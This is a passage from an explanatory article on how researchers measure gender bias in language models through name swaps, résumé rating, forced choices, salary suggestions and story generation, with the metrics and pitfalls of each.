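How a name splits into tokens also depends on the model. "Nancy" is one token in BERT but two in GPT-2, "N" and "ancy", so a list balanced by token count for one model may be unbalanced for another. Token count may not affect every model, since Bhetwal and colleagues saw no sign that it influenced their models' choices. Still, checking it takes only minutes, so there is little reason to skip it.

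Another check is to replace names with meaningless strings. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, did this with ColBERTv2, a search model that scores how well a document matches a query. Swapping one name for another in a short professional profile changed the score by 11.4 percent on average, while swapping in an invented string changed it by 13.7 percent. The comparison is rough because it used only five swaps of each type, and an invented string also removes a recognisable name. Even so, any change of spelling can be expected to change the score somewhat, so evidence of gender bias has to come from scores that differ consistently in one direction between women's and men's names.

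The job mentioned in a text can change what a name signals about gender. An and colleagues looked for this in the lists of numbers that four language models use to represent words. They used nine pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", to compute the direction in which the two members of a pair typically differ, then measured how far each first name lay along it. This measure correlated with the names' recorded gender shares at 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 in Mistral-7B.

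Adding an occupation changed how the model gendered a name. A sentence like "Jody is a nurse" moved the name towards the female end and raised the probability that the model would call Jody female, while "comedian" had the opposite effect. Strongly gendered names moved less than ambiguous ones, which is a second reason to set strict thresholds and a reason not to use unisex names as a neutral control. In a test that covers many jobs, the model may treat Jody as a woman when the job is nurse and as a man when it is comedian.

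Names also influenced how often models recognised occupations. An and colleagues put all 470 names into 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations. Llama-3.1-8B recognised dietitians more often under women's names and pastors more often under men's. The internal scores predicted such differences only roughly. Across occupations, the internal and external results correlated at 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. Accurate predictions would let a researcher find the affected occupations without running the task.

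Anyone who relied on the internal scores would have missed a strong bias for nurses and raised a false alarm about accountants, for whom the bias was negligible. For nurses, the correlation between how female a name is and how often Llama-3.1-8B got the occupation right was 0.66, but the internal score was only 0.12. For accountants, the correlation was −0.10 and the internal score was −0.42.

### The case against names as proxies

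Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, object to inferring gender from names at all. On validity, they argue that a name usually reflects a choice by someone's parents, whereas only the person can report their gender identity. Without asking people, nobody knows how often the inference is wrong, and an error rate from one population doesn't carry over to another. For example, Nicola and Andrea are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. South Indian names often indicate caste, and some people in China go by English nouns such as Cloud. Even within one country, the gender associated with a name can change over time.

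The ethical argument is that the errors fall mainly on people whom researchers already overlook. A list made from American birth records divides everybody into girls and boys, so it has no category for non-binary people. Trans people may have a name that the records assign to another gender. Gautam and colleagues cite a finding that half of gender-nonconforming people who change their name pick a neutral one, and a strict threshold discards neutral names. They add that using names to stand for gender reinforces a folk belief that gender is binary and that names reveal it.

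Gautam and colleagues supply part of a good defense of using names to audit software. They ask researchers to decide whether they are studying names themselves or using names to study people. They accept work on what models associate with names, and they consider it marginally acceptable to draw conclusions about gender bias from imaginary people with gendered names. They reject conclusions about real people whose gender the researcher has only guessed.

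A résumé test can acceptably use names to stand for gender, because software that screens applications receives applicants' names but seldom receives information about how they identify. A test that changes the name and records the rating therefore measures something that can happen to a real applicant. It supports a narrow claim, for example that a model rates a résumé lower when it carries a name that American parents give almost only to girls. It does not support the broader claim that the model discriminates against women, since many women have other kinds of names, or any claim about countries where the names have different associations.

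The reply answers the objection about validity better than the one about ethics. A test that compares a list of male names with a list of female names gives no result for non-binary applicants, however carefully its author words the conclusion. It also repeats the gender binary that Gautam and colleagues object to.

### Pronouns, titles and stated gender

A researcher can also signal gender with pronouns, with an honorific such as "Mrs.", or by stating it outright. These signals reveal less about race and age than a name does. Gerszberg and colleagues, who tested models from 2023 and 2024, repeated their résumé test with 25 gender-neutral names followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them". In LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral, the pay gap between women and men was about twice as large with pronouns as with gendered names. Results for "they/them" were inconsistent, and Gerszberg and colleagues suggest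 that the models may not have fully understood those pronouns on a résumé.

*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) tests how much the name contributes by comparing the effect of switching the name and pronoun together with the effect of switching only the pronoun beside a neutral name. Such comparisons also matter for hiring. In Keita and colleagues' matched résumés, the name, honorific and pronouns together accounted for part of the pay gap, and a résumé study in *PNAS* found that names and a stated gender did not always agree.

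Tonneau and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Besides names, they signalled a user's gender through a stated description and through earlier conversations with people of that gender. They tested three models, including GPT-5.2, on three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice, at least two signals gave gender gaps in opposite directions, by more than sampling error would explain. A study with only one signal would have reached the opposite conclusion from the one most signals supported 22.6 percent of the time.

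Names never differed from that majority on gender. This is encouraging for name tests, but the names came from three lists, so they may have counted towards the majority more than once.

Different signals of a user's identity can produce different results, sometimes because a model barely detects one of them. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99 percent of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only 9 to 36 percent of the time when it gave just a name. Gender is probably easier to infer from a name, so weak signals may be less of a problem in gender tests. Signals also differ in what else they convey or change. A name also suggests race and age, while an earlier conversation changes the topic and length of the prompt. Stating a gender might even lead a model to avoid answers that look biased.

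When names and pronouns give different results, both can be right, because the model may have no single response to gender. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each signal separately, along with the range across signals. For an audit of résumé software, it makes sense to give names the most weight, since almost every résumé has a name on it and few state a gender. A stated gender may matter more for a chat assistant that stores facts about its users.

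### Giving invented names a gender

In a role-to-name test, the model chooses the name, such as Alex or Wei for a plumber, and the researcher must decide whether to count the character as a woman or a man. If the story uses pronouns, they usually show the character's gender. If it doesn't, researchers look up the name in birth records or use a classifier, a service that returns a gender and a confidence score for each name.

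Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, tested three such services on 11,999 marathon runners from 137 countries who had reported their own gender. If unclassified names count as errors, NamSor was wrong for 4.8 percent of runners, genderize.io for 8.0 percent and Gender API for 8.7 percent. The error rates were between 0.4 and 2.4 percent for Europeans, but between 12.8 and 18.6 percent for Asians. Many Chinese given names suit both genders, and different names can look identical when written in Latin letters.

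These errors do not cancel out. If $s$ is the true share of women among the invented people, $a$ the proportion of women whom the classifier labels as men, and $b$ the proportion of men whom it labels as women, then

$$\text{observed share of women} = s(1-a) + (1-s)b.$$

Gender API labelled about 12 percent of the women as men and 5 percent of the men as women. At those rates, a set of nurses that is 90 percent women would be measured as about 80 percent women, and a balanced set as 46.5 percent. These errors understate a heavy skew and make a balanced model seem to lean towards men. The distortion is tiny for stories with names like Emily and Greg, but it becomes serious when the prompts are in Chinese or ask for characters from Asia.

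Accepting only confident labels reduces errors but leaves more names unlabeled. When Sebo and colleagues accepted only NamSor labels with at least 90 percent confidence, errors among the classified names fell from 4.8 to 1.1 percent, but about a fifth of the runners no longer had a label. If the unlabeled names belong to women more often than to men, dropping them changes the share of women in the sample.

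Using a language model as the classifier brings the same trade-off. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested several models and older tools on 10,000 Chinese names in Latin letters, chosen to include many ambiguous ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Unknown" for 91.8 percent of them. Its label agreed with the name's majority gender for 85.1 percent of the rest, against 70.4 percent for genderize.io, which labelled far more names. Haiku's rate was higher because it skipped the hard names. On the 735 names that both labelled, each agreed with the majority gender 85.4 percent of the time.

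Unisex names need their own counting rule. If 60 percent of the people called Miaoran are women, a majority rule counts every Miaoran as a woman. A researcher could instead count each one as 0.6 of a woman, but this assumes that the name has the same gender split in the model's output as in the population. The model may well use the same unisex name for female nurses and male plumbers, and fractional counting would then hide part of the stereotype. Leaving such names out also loses information, since a character called Alex with no pronouns may be a case where the model left gender open, which is the ideal answer under some definitions of bias. It is safer to report separate figures for women, men and undetermined characters in each job.

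None of these rules can identify a non-binary character from a name. Pipal and colleagues cite a survey by Lockhart and colleagues in which 19,924 scholars reported their own identities. Every gender classifier tested mislabelled all 139 non-binary respondents.

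## Tests that give the model a name and record what it decides

Once researchers have two lists of names, they must choose what to ask the model about the people with those names. The model can guess a person's job, score a résumé, pick one of two candidates, answer a yes-or-no question, or suggest a salary. The choice matters because the same model can favour women in one format and men in another.

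### Guessing a person's job

For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which states the person's job, and trained programs to predict the job from the rest. For example, a biography that mentions patient support and diabetes probably belongs to a nurse.

This task has right answers, so the score can use accuracy. For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the true positive rate, which is the share of people in that job whom the program labels correctly. They did this separately for women and men and subtracted:

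$$\text{gap}_y = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid \text{woman}, Y = y) - P(\hat{Y} = y \mid \text{man}, Y = y),$$

where $Y$ is the person's real occupation and $\hat{Y}$ is the program's answer. Suppose a program recognises 60 of 100 women surgeons and 75 of 100 men. The gap is 60 − 75, or −15 percentage points. A recruiter who used this program to find surgeons would start with a pool that was half women and end with a list of 135 people that was 44 percent women.

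In De-Arteaga and colleagues' study, the simplest program, which only registered which words a biography contained, correctly identified 54.5 percent of the women surgeons and 71 percent of the men. Women made up 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6 percent of those the program identified. Across the 28 occupations, the gap correlated at 0.85 with the share of women in the job, so the program tended to miss a larger share of whichever gender was in the minority. The researchers also simulated using the people identified in one round as the candidates for the next, and the imbalance grew with each round.

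This gap doesn't isolate the effect of a name, because the women and men in the data are different people, who may describe themselves differently or specialise in different things. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles, the gaps shrank, but some stayed large, and the correlation with the share of women fell only to 0.74. They also ran a swap test that removed the first name from each biography and exchanged words such as "she" and "he", leaving the rest unchanged. The simplest program changed its answer for 5.5 percent of the biographies, and the two more complex ones for 12.2 and 4.6 percent. An, Baumler and colleagues avoided comparing different people by putting every name into the same biographies.

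### Questions the text cannot answer

A researcher can also ask a question that the text doesn't answer, so any consistent preference must come from the model. Li, Khot and colleagues (2020) built such a test, called UnQover, in *UNQOVERing Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions*. One of its texts states only that Gerald lives in the same city as Jennifer, and the question is "Who was a hunter?"

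RoBERTa, a language model of that period, gave Jennifer a score of 0.73 as the hunter and Gerald 0.26, but this apparent link between women and hunting disappears when Jennifer comes first in the sentence. The meaning of the question also had little effect on the scores. Jennifer scored highly as the hunter and, on average, even higher as the person who could never be one.

| First name in the text | Question | Gerald | Jennifer |
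|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald | Who was a hunter? | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Jennifer | Who was a hunter? | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Gerald | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Jennifer | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Li and colleagues correct for both problems at once. For each person $x$, they average the scores over the two word orders and subtract the same average for the negated question:

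$$B(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S_{1}(x, a) + S_{2}(x, a)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S_{1}(x, \bar{a}) + S_{2}(x, \bar{a})\right].$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scores under the two orders, $a$ is the question and $\bar{a}$ is its negation. The final score compares the two people:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[B(\text{Gerald}) - B(\text{Jennifer})\right].$$

For Gerald, $B$ is 0.40 − 0.235, or 0.165. For Jennifer it is 0.59 − 0.74, or −0.15. Half the difference is about 0.16, and since it is positive, the model leans towards Gerald as the hunter, the reverse of its first answer. (Li and colleagues print 0.31 for this example, which leaves out the final halving in their own formula.)

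The full gender test used 140 names and 70 occupations. Among the five models trained on one popular set of questions, changing the order of the names moved a name's score by 0.15 to 0.57 on average. The largest bias for any occupation was 0.41, so the effect of name order could easily be larger than the bias. After the correction, all five models linked nurses, fashion models and dancers more strongly with women than most other jobs. The smallest of the five favoured men for every occupation, though less so for fashion models and teachers than for drivers and architects. An occupation's score can therefore combine a model's general lean towards one gender with a stereotype about the job.

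UnQover measures association, since its texts don't involve job applicants. The hiring tests below measure the same kind of preference in decisions about applicants, and some of them have the same problem with word order.

### Ranking résumés by similarity

An employer with thousands of applications may use a program to find the few hundred closest to the job description before anyone reads them. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models made for this purpose. Each model computes one embedding for a whole document instead of one for each word.

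Wilson and Caliskan put a name at the top of each of 554 real résumés, always with the surname Williams and with 20 first names for each combination of two races and two genders. They then compared every résumé $r$ with 571 job descriptions, using ten wordings of the instruction to find suitable candidates. The score for a résumé and a job description $d$ was the average similarity over those wordings:

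$$\text{sim}(r, d) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{t=1}^{10} \cos(v_r, v_{d,t}),$$

where $v_r$ is the embedding of the résumé and $v_{d,t}$ that of the description with wording $t$. They selected the top 10 percent of résumés for each description and checked whether women's and men's names appeared equally often, as they did in the full pool.

Three models were each tested on nine occupations, for a total of 27 tests. Men's names came out significantly ahead in 14 tests (51.9 percent) and women's names in 3 (11.1 percent), while 10 showed no significant difference. The 51.9 percent is the share of tests in which men's names came out significantly ahead, whatever the margin, not the share of selected candidates who were men. The tests are not fully independent, because all three models descend from Mistral-7B.

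The breakdown by race makes the result harder to interpret. Among white names, women's were ahead in 7 tests and men's in 5. Among Black names, women's were ahead in 18 and men's in 4. Yet men's names were ahead more often when Wilson and Caliskan pooled the races. They take results like this as evidence that the effects of race and gender don't simply add up. The design may also contribute, since each comparison takes the top 10 percent of a different pool, and the counts don't reflect how far ahead either group was.

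When Wilson and Caliskan cut the résumés down to a name and a job title, 6 more tests showed a significant gender difference, all in favour of women. These 2024 results apply to programs that compare documents but don't generate text. Most later audits test chat models, which a user can ask for a judgement.

### Rating one résumé at a time

The most direct approach is to ask the model to rate a candidate with a number. A researcher can have the model rate every résumé under both a woman's and a man's name, or give each résumé one name chosen at random, as in a field experiment.

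In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned names to about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs and had GPT-3.5 score each one from 0 to 100. They assembled the résumés from realistic pieces of education, work history and skills. Women's résumés scored 0.45 points higher than men's on average. Compared with white men's résumés, Black women's scored 0.38 points higher, white women's 0.22 points higher and Black men's 0.30 points lower.

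Half a point out of 100 sounds like nothing, but GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. A small average difference therefore means that a few candidates moved up or down a whole step, which matters if an employer applies a cut-off. For a cut-off $c$, the gap in the share of candidates who pass is

$$P(\text{score} \geq c \mid \text{woman}) - P(\text{score} \geq c \mid \text{man}).$$

With a cut-off of 80, about 35 percent of candidates passed. Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, white women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely. The advantage for women appeared both in jobs with many women and in jobs with few. The team later extended the experiment to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70B. In its summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the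 team reports that all five models gave women higher scores.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in *JobFair*, which tested ten models of that time. They didn't use names, because a name also hints at class and nationality. Instead, they took 300 real résumés, 100 each from healthcare, finance and construction, and made three versions of each, one with the line "Gender: Female", one with "Gender: Male" and one with neither.

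Some models give higher scores than others, so Wang and colleagues converted the scores into ranks. The best-scoring version of a résumé gets rank 1 and the worst gets rank 3, and tied versions share the average of their ranks. If the female version scores 8 and the other two score 7, the female version gets rank 1 and the others get 2.5 each, a rank gap of 1.5. Ranks can be compared across models, but they omit the size of the difference. In this example, the ranks would be the same if the other two versions had scored 3.

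All ten models ranked the female version higher on average, and for seven of them the difference was statistically significant in at least one industry. In five models, men did significantly worse in healthcare than in the other industries. If the models use gender to fill in missing information, a longer résumé should shrink the gap. Wang and colleagues tested this by shortening the résumés to roughly 60, 40 and 10 percent of their content, and found no significant change in eight of the ten models.

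### Choosing between candidates

A forced-choice test shows the model two candidates, a man and a woman, and asks it to pick one. This resembles real hiring, where employers rarely have a place for everyone who scores 8 out of 10. An unbiased model should pick the woman half the time, so the score is the percentage of trials in which it picks her, minus 50.

As in UnQover, the order of the candidates can distort the result. Let $w_1$ be the woman's rate of winning when she is listed first and $w_2$ her rate when she is listed second. Suppose she wins 60 percent of the time in first place and 50 percent in second. Her rate with the effect of order removed is

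$$\frac{w_1 + w_2}{2} = \frac{60 + 50}{2} = 55 \text{ percent}.$$

A researcher who always listed the woman first would report that the model chose her 60 percent of the time, 10 points above an even split instead of the real 5. If the researcher always listed her second, they would find no preference.

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, ran a balanced version of this test on 22 models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025. For each of 70 professions, he had models write ten job descriptions and ten résumés. He then showed each tested model a job description with two résumés, one under a woman's name and one under a man's, and repeated the request with the names exchanged. This cancels out the effects of the résumés' order and any difference in their quality.

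Over about 30,700 decisions, the models chose the female candidate 56.9 percent of the time, and all 22 models significantly favoured women. The order in which the candidates were listed mattered more than their gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5 percent of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured that candidate.

These two totals imply that a woman won about 70 percent of the time when listed first and about 43 percent when listed second. A test of the same models with the same résumés would have suggested that the models prefer men if it had always listed the man first.

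In Rozado's test, adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the women's share slightly, to 58.9 percent. Rozado also checked whether the names caused the preference by replacing them with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternating which label stood for the woman. This made the choices equal between women and men.

Rozado also had the same models score the same résumés one at a time from 1 to 10. Women's average scores were higher by a negligible amount, and no single model showed a significant difference. A forced choice magnifies small preferences because the model must pick someone even when it would score both candidates 8. The 56.9 percent figure comes from choices between closely matched candidates. If one candidate were clearly better, the name might make little difference, but Rozado's study didn't test that.

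A model can also choose from a longer list. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3-70B eight first names, one woman's and one man's from each of four racial groups, and asked for the best person for a job. They provided no résumés and told the models only that the candidates had similar education and experience. They shuffled the names to cancel out effects of order. In the 30 occupations that they could match to US labour statistics, GPT-3.5 chose mostly women's names for 23 and Llama 3 for 22, though women were the majority of workers in only 15. Across all 40 occupations tested, GPT-3.5 chose white women's names most often in 28 and Llama 3 in 26.

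### Suggesting a salary

Nghiem and colleagues also asked the two models what to pay each candidate, and here the preference for women mostly reversed. They took 20 real biographies for each of 28 occupations, removed signs of gender, and inserted each of 320 names. The gap for an occupation is

$$\text{pay gap} = \frac{\text{average difference between women's and men's offers}}{\text{average offer to men}} \times 100,$$

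with the difference computed within each biography, so that a senior surgeon's salary is never compared with a junior one's. On average, the gaps were 0.73 percent in GPT-3.5 and 1.17 percent in Llama 3, ignoring direction. Where they were statistically significant, women nearly always got the lower offer. The exceptions were rappers in both models, and DJs and fashion models in Llama 3. On a salary of $100,000, gaps of this size come to about $700 and $1,200.

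When the request included no biography, GPT-3.5's offers to women and men differed significantly in only 4 of the 28 occupations, and women were offered more in 3 of those. Llama 3's offers differed significantly in 12, and women were offered less in 11 of those. The amount of information in the request can therefore affect both the size and the direction of the gap.

Gerszberg and colleagues found the same split between getting the job and being paid for it. They published their study in April 2026, but it grew out of a 2024 thesis and covers models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.0. The answers to their three questions did not agree:

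- **Hiring.** Averaged over all models, women were 14 percent more likely than men to get a "yes". With the basic instructions and gendered names, however, the difference was statistically significant in only two of six models.
- **Qualifications.** Most models rated women as slightly more qualified.
- **Pay.** Every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average.

To compare pay across very different jobs, Gerszberg and colleagues standardised each offer. They subtracted the average offer for that résumé and divided by the spread of offers for it, so that a chief executive's résumé would not count for more than a cook's. In dollar terms, the pay gap across all industries combined was under 3 cents on the dollar. The widest gap they report is 11 cents, for consultants. It came from Mistral, in a version of the test that used pronouns and told the model to uphold diversity and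 fairness.

The model answered each question without seeing its other answers, so it can't have lowered women's pay to make up for hiring more of them. With the same résumés and mostly the same models, an audit would have reported a mild bias towards women if it covered only hiring, and towards men if it covered only pay.

### Yes or no

The simplest format is a yes-or-no decision on a single candidate. In their June 2026 test, Gao and colleagues had thirteen models each judge 48,048 pairs of matching profiles this way. Most pairs get the same answer twice and drop out of the calculation. If $c$ is the number of pairs in which only the woman gets a "yes", $b$ the number in which only the man does, and $n$ the number of all pairs, then

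$$\text{gender gap} = \frac{c - b}{n} \times 100.$$

GPT-3.5 said yes only to the woman in 827 pairs and only to the man in 1,750, which gives a gap of −1.92 percentage points. It was the only 2023 model in the test and the only one that significantly favoured men. Ten of the other twelve significantly favoured women, and two showed no clear difference. The table gives the results for nine models, with the signs reversed from the original so that a plus sign means an advantage for women. The four models not in the table had gaps between +0.41 and +0.84.

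| Model | Released | Candidates approved | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | −1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | +5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 57% | +1.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 45% | +0.03 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 46% | +2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | +0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 81% | −0.11 (not significant) |
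| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | +0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | +0.67 |

The gaps in the four models from 2026 are all smaller than 0.7 points, so if there is a trend, it runs from favouring men to favouring women and then towards equal treatment. Gao and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models to get one-word answers. An employer who left it on might get different decisions.

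Names can affect a model's decisions even when the gap is near zero. Changing the name changed GPT-5.4-mini's answer in 3,422 pairs, about 7 percent, but the cases favouring women and those favouring men nearly cancelled out. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with gender, since any two names differ in other ways too.

### Why the directions differ

The retrieval models of 2024 mostly favoured men, although they are newer than GPT-3.5, so the results as a whole don't show a simple shift from older models that favour men to newer ones that favour women. But retrieval models are a different type of program from GPT-3.5, and a fair comparison over time has to stay within one type.

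The bigger problem is that Gao and colleagues' case for a reversal depends entirely on GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023 they tested, and other studies found that it favoured women. An, Huang and colleagues found that it scored women higher. Wang and colleagues found that it ranked the female version of a résumé significantly higher in all three industries, and Nghiem and colleagues found that it chose women's names for most jobs. So GPT-3.5 favoured men when it gave yes-or-no answers and when it suggested salaries for people with biographies, but favoured women when it gave scores or picked from a list.

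These studies did not all use the same version of GPT-3.5, which could explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, a 2025 audit of ChatGPT's pay advice, cites two earlier résumé studies that tested the same version. One found extensive gender and racial bias, and the other found neither.

Gao and colleagues show that GPT-3.5 behaved differently from the later models when all were given the same instructions and profiles. Among OpenAI's models, the gaps were −1.92, +1.85 and −0.11 points for those from 2023, 2024 and 2026. But these results don't establish that models from 2023 generally favoured men in hiring, and the other studies of GPT-3.5 are evidence against that.

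A yes-or-no test shows a name's effect only on candidates near the model's cutoff, whereas an average score counts every candidate equally. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 approved 91 percent of the candidates, so a name could change the outcome only for those who were weakest by its criteria. Claude 3 Haiku approved 25 percent, so a name mattered only near the top. A model could therefore give women slightly higher scores on average and still reject more women than men at the bottom of the scale. Whether GPT-3.5 did this is unknown, but a researcher could find out by asking for scores and yes-or-no answers on the same profiles.

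The result can also depend on which decision the test records. In two studies with different names and résumés, models that were more willing to hire women also offered them less money. Most of these models are now obsolete, so the finding may not hold for current ones, but it is a good reason to test pay separately from hiring.

The choice of occupations seems to affect the size of the gap more than its direction, at least for chat models. In Rozado's test, the models tended to choose women more often in professions with a higher share of women (a correlation of 0.48). They still chose women more often than men in all 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters was not significant. In Wang and colleagues' results, the gap was largest in healthcare, where most workers are women. An audit of only nurses and teachers would therefore probably exaggerate a model's overall preference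 for women, and an audit of only carpenters might miss it. The retrieval models show no such pattern. One of them favoured women in three occupations, including engineering, where only 15 percent of workers are women.

### What the researchers suppose about training

None of these experiments shows why a model favors one gender. After a model learns from a huge body of text, developers use human feedback to train it to give more helpful and less offensive answers, a stage often called alignment. Several of the researchers suspect that alignment overcorrects for prejudice in the text. An, Huang and colleagues suggest this in their VoxDev article, but add that the text itself may overrepresent certain views. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that a model overcorrects when a question looks like a test of bias. Nghiem and colleagues suspect that alignment might explain why women do better in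 hiring and worse in pay. Rozado leaves the cause open.

The idea is plausible, and it would explain why open prejudice against women is rare in recent models while a less obvious pay gap could remain. But a preference for women might also come from the training text, for instance if many job advertisements in it encourage women to apply. Results from finished models can't distinguish between the two explanations.

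Gao and colleagues offer one piece of indirect evidence, but it depends on a single model, GPT-3.5. Among their models, those that favoured Black candidates also tended to favour women, as one would expect if alignment pushed both preferences in the same direction. In their published figures, the correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about 0.3 across the thirteen models and roughly zero without GPT-3.5. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had the largest gap in favour of Black candidates but only a modest one in favour of women, while Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gap in favour of women and no significant racial gap.

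A direct test would run the same hiring experiment on one model before and after alignment and compare the two gaps. Developers of open models often publish both versions, so outsiders could do this, but none of these studies did.

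## Tests that give the model a role and count the names it invents

In a role-to-name test, the researcher supplies the job and the model supplies the person. Early versions did not ask for a whole person, but compared the probabilities of male and female words after an unfinished sentence such as "The plumber was a". DeepMind tested its model Gopher this way in 2021. The developers of Megatron-Turing, a model from the same period, used 323 occupations and four words: "male", "man", "female" and "woman". Their score averages over the $N$ occupations $o$:

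$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left[\log P(\text{female word} \mid o)-\log P(\text{male word}\mid o)\right].$$

A score of zero means no lean toward male or female words. Megatron-Turing scored −0.77, and the male words were more probable for 78 percent of the occupations. If the logarithms are natural, −0.77 means the male words were typically about 2.2 times as probable as the female ones.

Such a score depends heavily on the choice of words. Gopher's developers found much less bias when they counted only "male" and "female" than when they used a long list of gendered words. Changing "was" to "is" also altered the result. One likely reason is that "The plumber was a" is seldom followed by a gendered word, so the score compares two rare events. Writers also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse", which could raise the probability of "male" after jobs that people associate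 with women.

Asking for a story avoids the word list because the model has to choose a character. It is also closer to how people use chat models.

### From a job title to a count

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Evan Chen and colleagues ran such a test by having models write stories. They built their list of 106 occupations by matching US labour statistics with Kennison and Trofe's stereotype ratings. Their prompt gives the main character's occupation, without mentioning gender, and asks for the character's full name and the story's opening and setting. They sent the prompt 75 times for each occupation to each of ten models, which produced 79,500 stories.

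Each request went into a fresh conversation, which matters because a model that can see its earlier stories can balance the next one against them. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports that, with a prompting method meant to reduce bias, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote exactly 12 stories about women and 12 about men for 21 of 25 occupational groups. Independent stories would almost never split evenly in so many groups, since a fair coin gives exactly 12 heads in 24 throws only 16 percent of the time. The method had probably led the model to aim for a balanced set, so the result is weak evidence of what a parent who asks for one story will get.

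The next step is to identify the main character and their gender. Lum and colleagues counted gendered pronouns. They classified a text as being about a man if more than half were male, and as being about a woman otherwise, even if there was a tie. They dropped texts without any gendered pronouns. Chen and colleagues used the character's name instead, because a story may call several people "she" and a first-person story may contain no gendered pronouns. Such first-person stories are common. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had a model write 9,600 stories about workers whose gender they had specified, and 15.9 percent were first-person stories with no gendered pronouns.

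Both methods make mistakes. Chen and colleagues checked 3,000 stories by hand and found that their name classifier was right for 98.77 percent. Gadhia and colleagues had a language model judge the character's gender from each story, and its answer matched the specified gender 90.5 percent of the time. The researcher then calculates the share of women for each job and compares it with the chosen reference point.

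### Three scores from the same stories

There are several ways to turn the shares for many jobs into one number, and they answer different questions. Lum and colleagues define three. Let $p_o^m$ and $p_o^f$ be the shares of men and women in the stories about job $o$, and let $O$ be the number of jobs. The skew is the average lean towards one gender:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_{o}\left(p_o^m - p_o^f\right).$$

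Lum and colleagues subtract women from men here, the opposite order from the gender gap, so a negative skew means more women. The neutrality score drops the sign before averaging:

$$\text{neutrality score} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_{o}\left|p_o^m - p_o^f\right|.$$

Its name is misleading, because a higher score means that the output is further from equal shares. For the stereotype score, each job needs a label that says which gender people expect. If $p_o^s$ is the share of characters who fit the label and $p_o^a$ the share who go against it, then

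$$\text{stereotype score} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_{o}\left(p_o^s - p_o^a\right).$$

A hypothetical model gives female names to 95 percent of its nurses, 70 percent of its lawyers and 40 percent of its mechanics. Nurse counts as a female job, and lawyer and mechanic count as male ones.

| Job | Women | Men minus women | Distance from equal | Fits the label minus goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 95% | −0.90 | 0.90 | +0.90 |
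| Lawyer | 70% | −0.40 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mechanic | 40% | +0.20 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| **Average** | | **−0.37** (skew) | **0.50** (neutrality) | **+0.23** (stereotype) |

Two thirds of the characters are women, but the output still follows stereotypes about who does which job. Someone who saw only the skew towards women might conclude that the model had overcome those stereotypes, and might miss the skew if given only the stereotype score.

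The stereotype score also depends on the debatable choice of how to label law. The score would be +0.50 if law counted as a female job and +0.55 if the researcher left it out as neutral.

The mix of jobs matters too. Suppose a list has equal numbers of male and female jobs, as the WinoBias list does. Write $M$ for the average of men minus women over the male jobs and $F$ for the same average over the female jobs. Then

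$$\text{skew} = \frac{M+F}{2}, \qquad \text{stereotype score} = \frac{M-F}{2}.$$

If the share of women rises by ten points in every job, $M$ and $F$ both fall by 0.20. The skew also falls by 0.20, but the stereotype score doesn't change. A developer could therefore raise the share of women equally in every job without reducing stereotyping as this score measures it. On an unbalanced list, however, the skew affects the stereotype score. The invented list has two male jobs and one female job, so the general lean towards women lowers its stereotype score. Giving both kinds of job equal weight raises the score from +0.23 to +0.40.

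Chance alone pushes the neutrality score above zero. Lum and colleagues ran some of their models 30 times per job. A model that chose women and men with equal probability would rarely produce exactly 15 of each, and an imbalance in either direction raises the score. The expected score for such a model is about 0.14 with 30 runs and about 0.10 with 64 runs, the number they used for their other models. Neutrality scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable without a correction.

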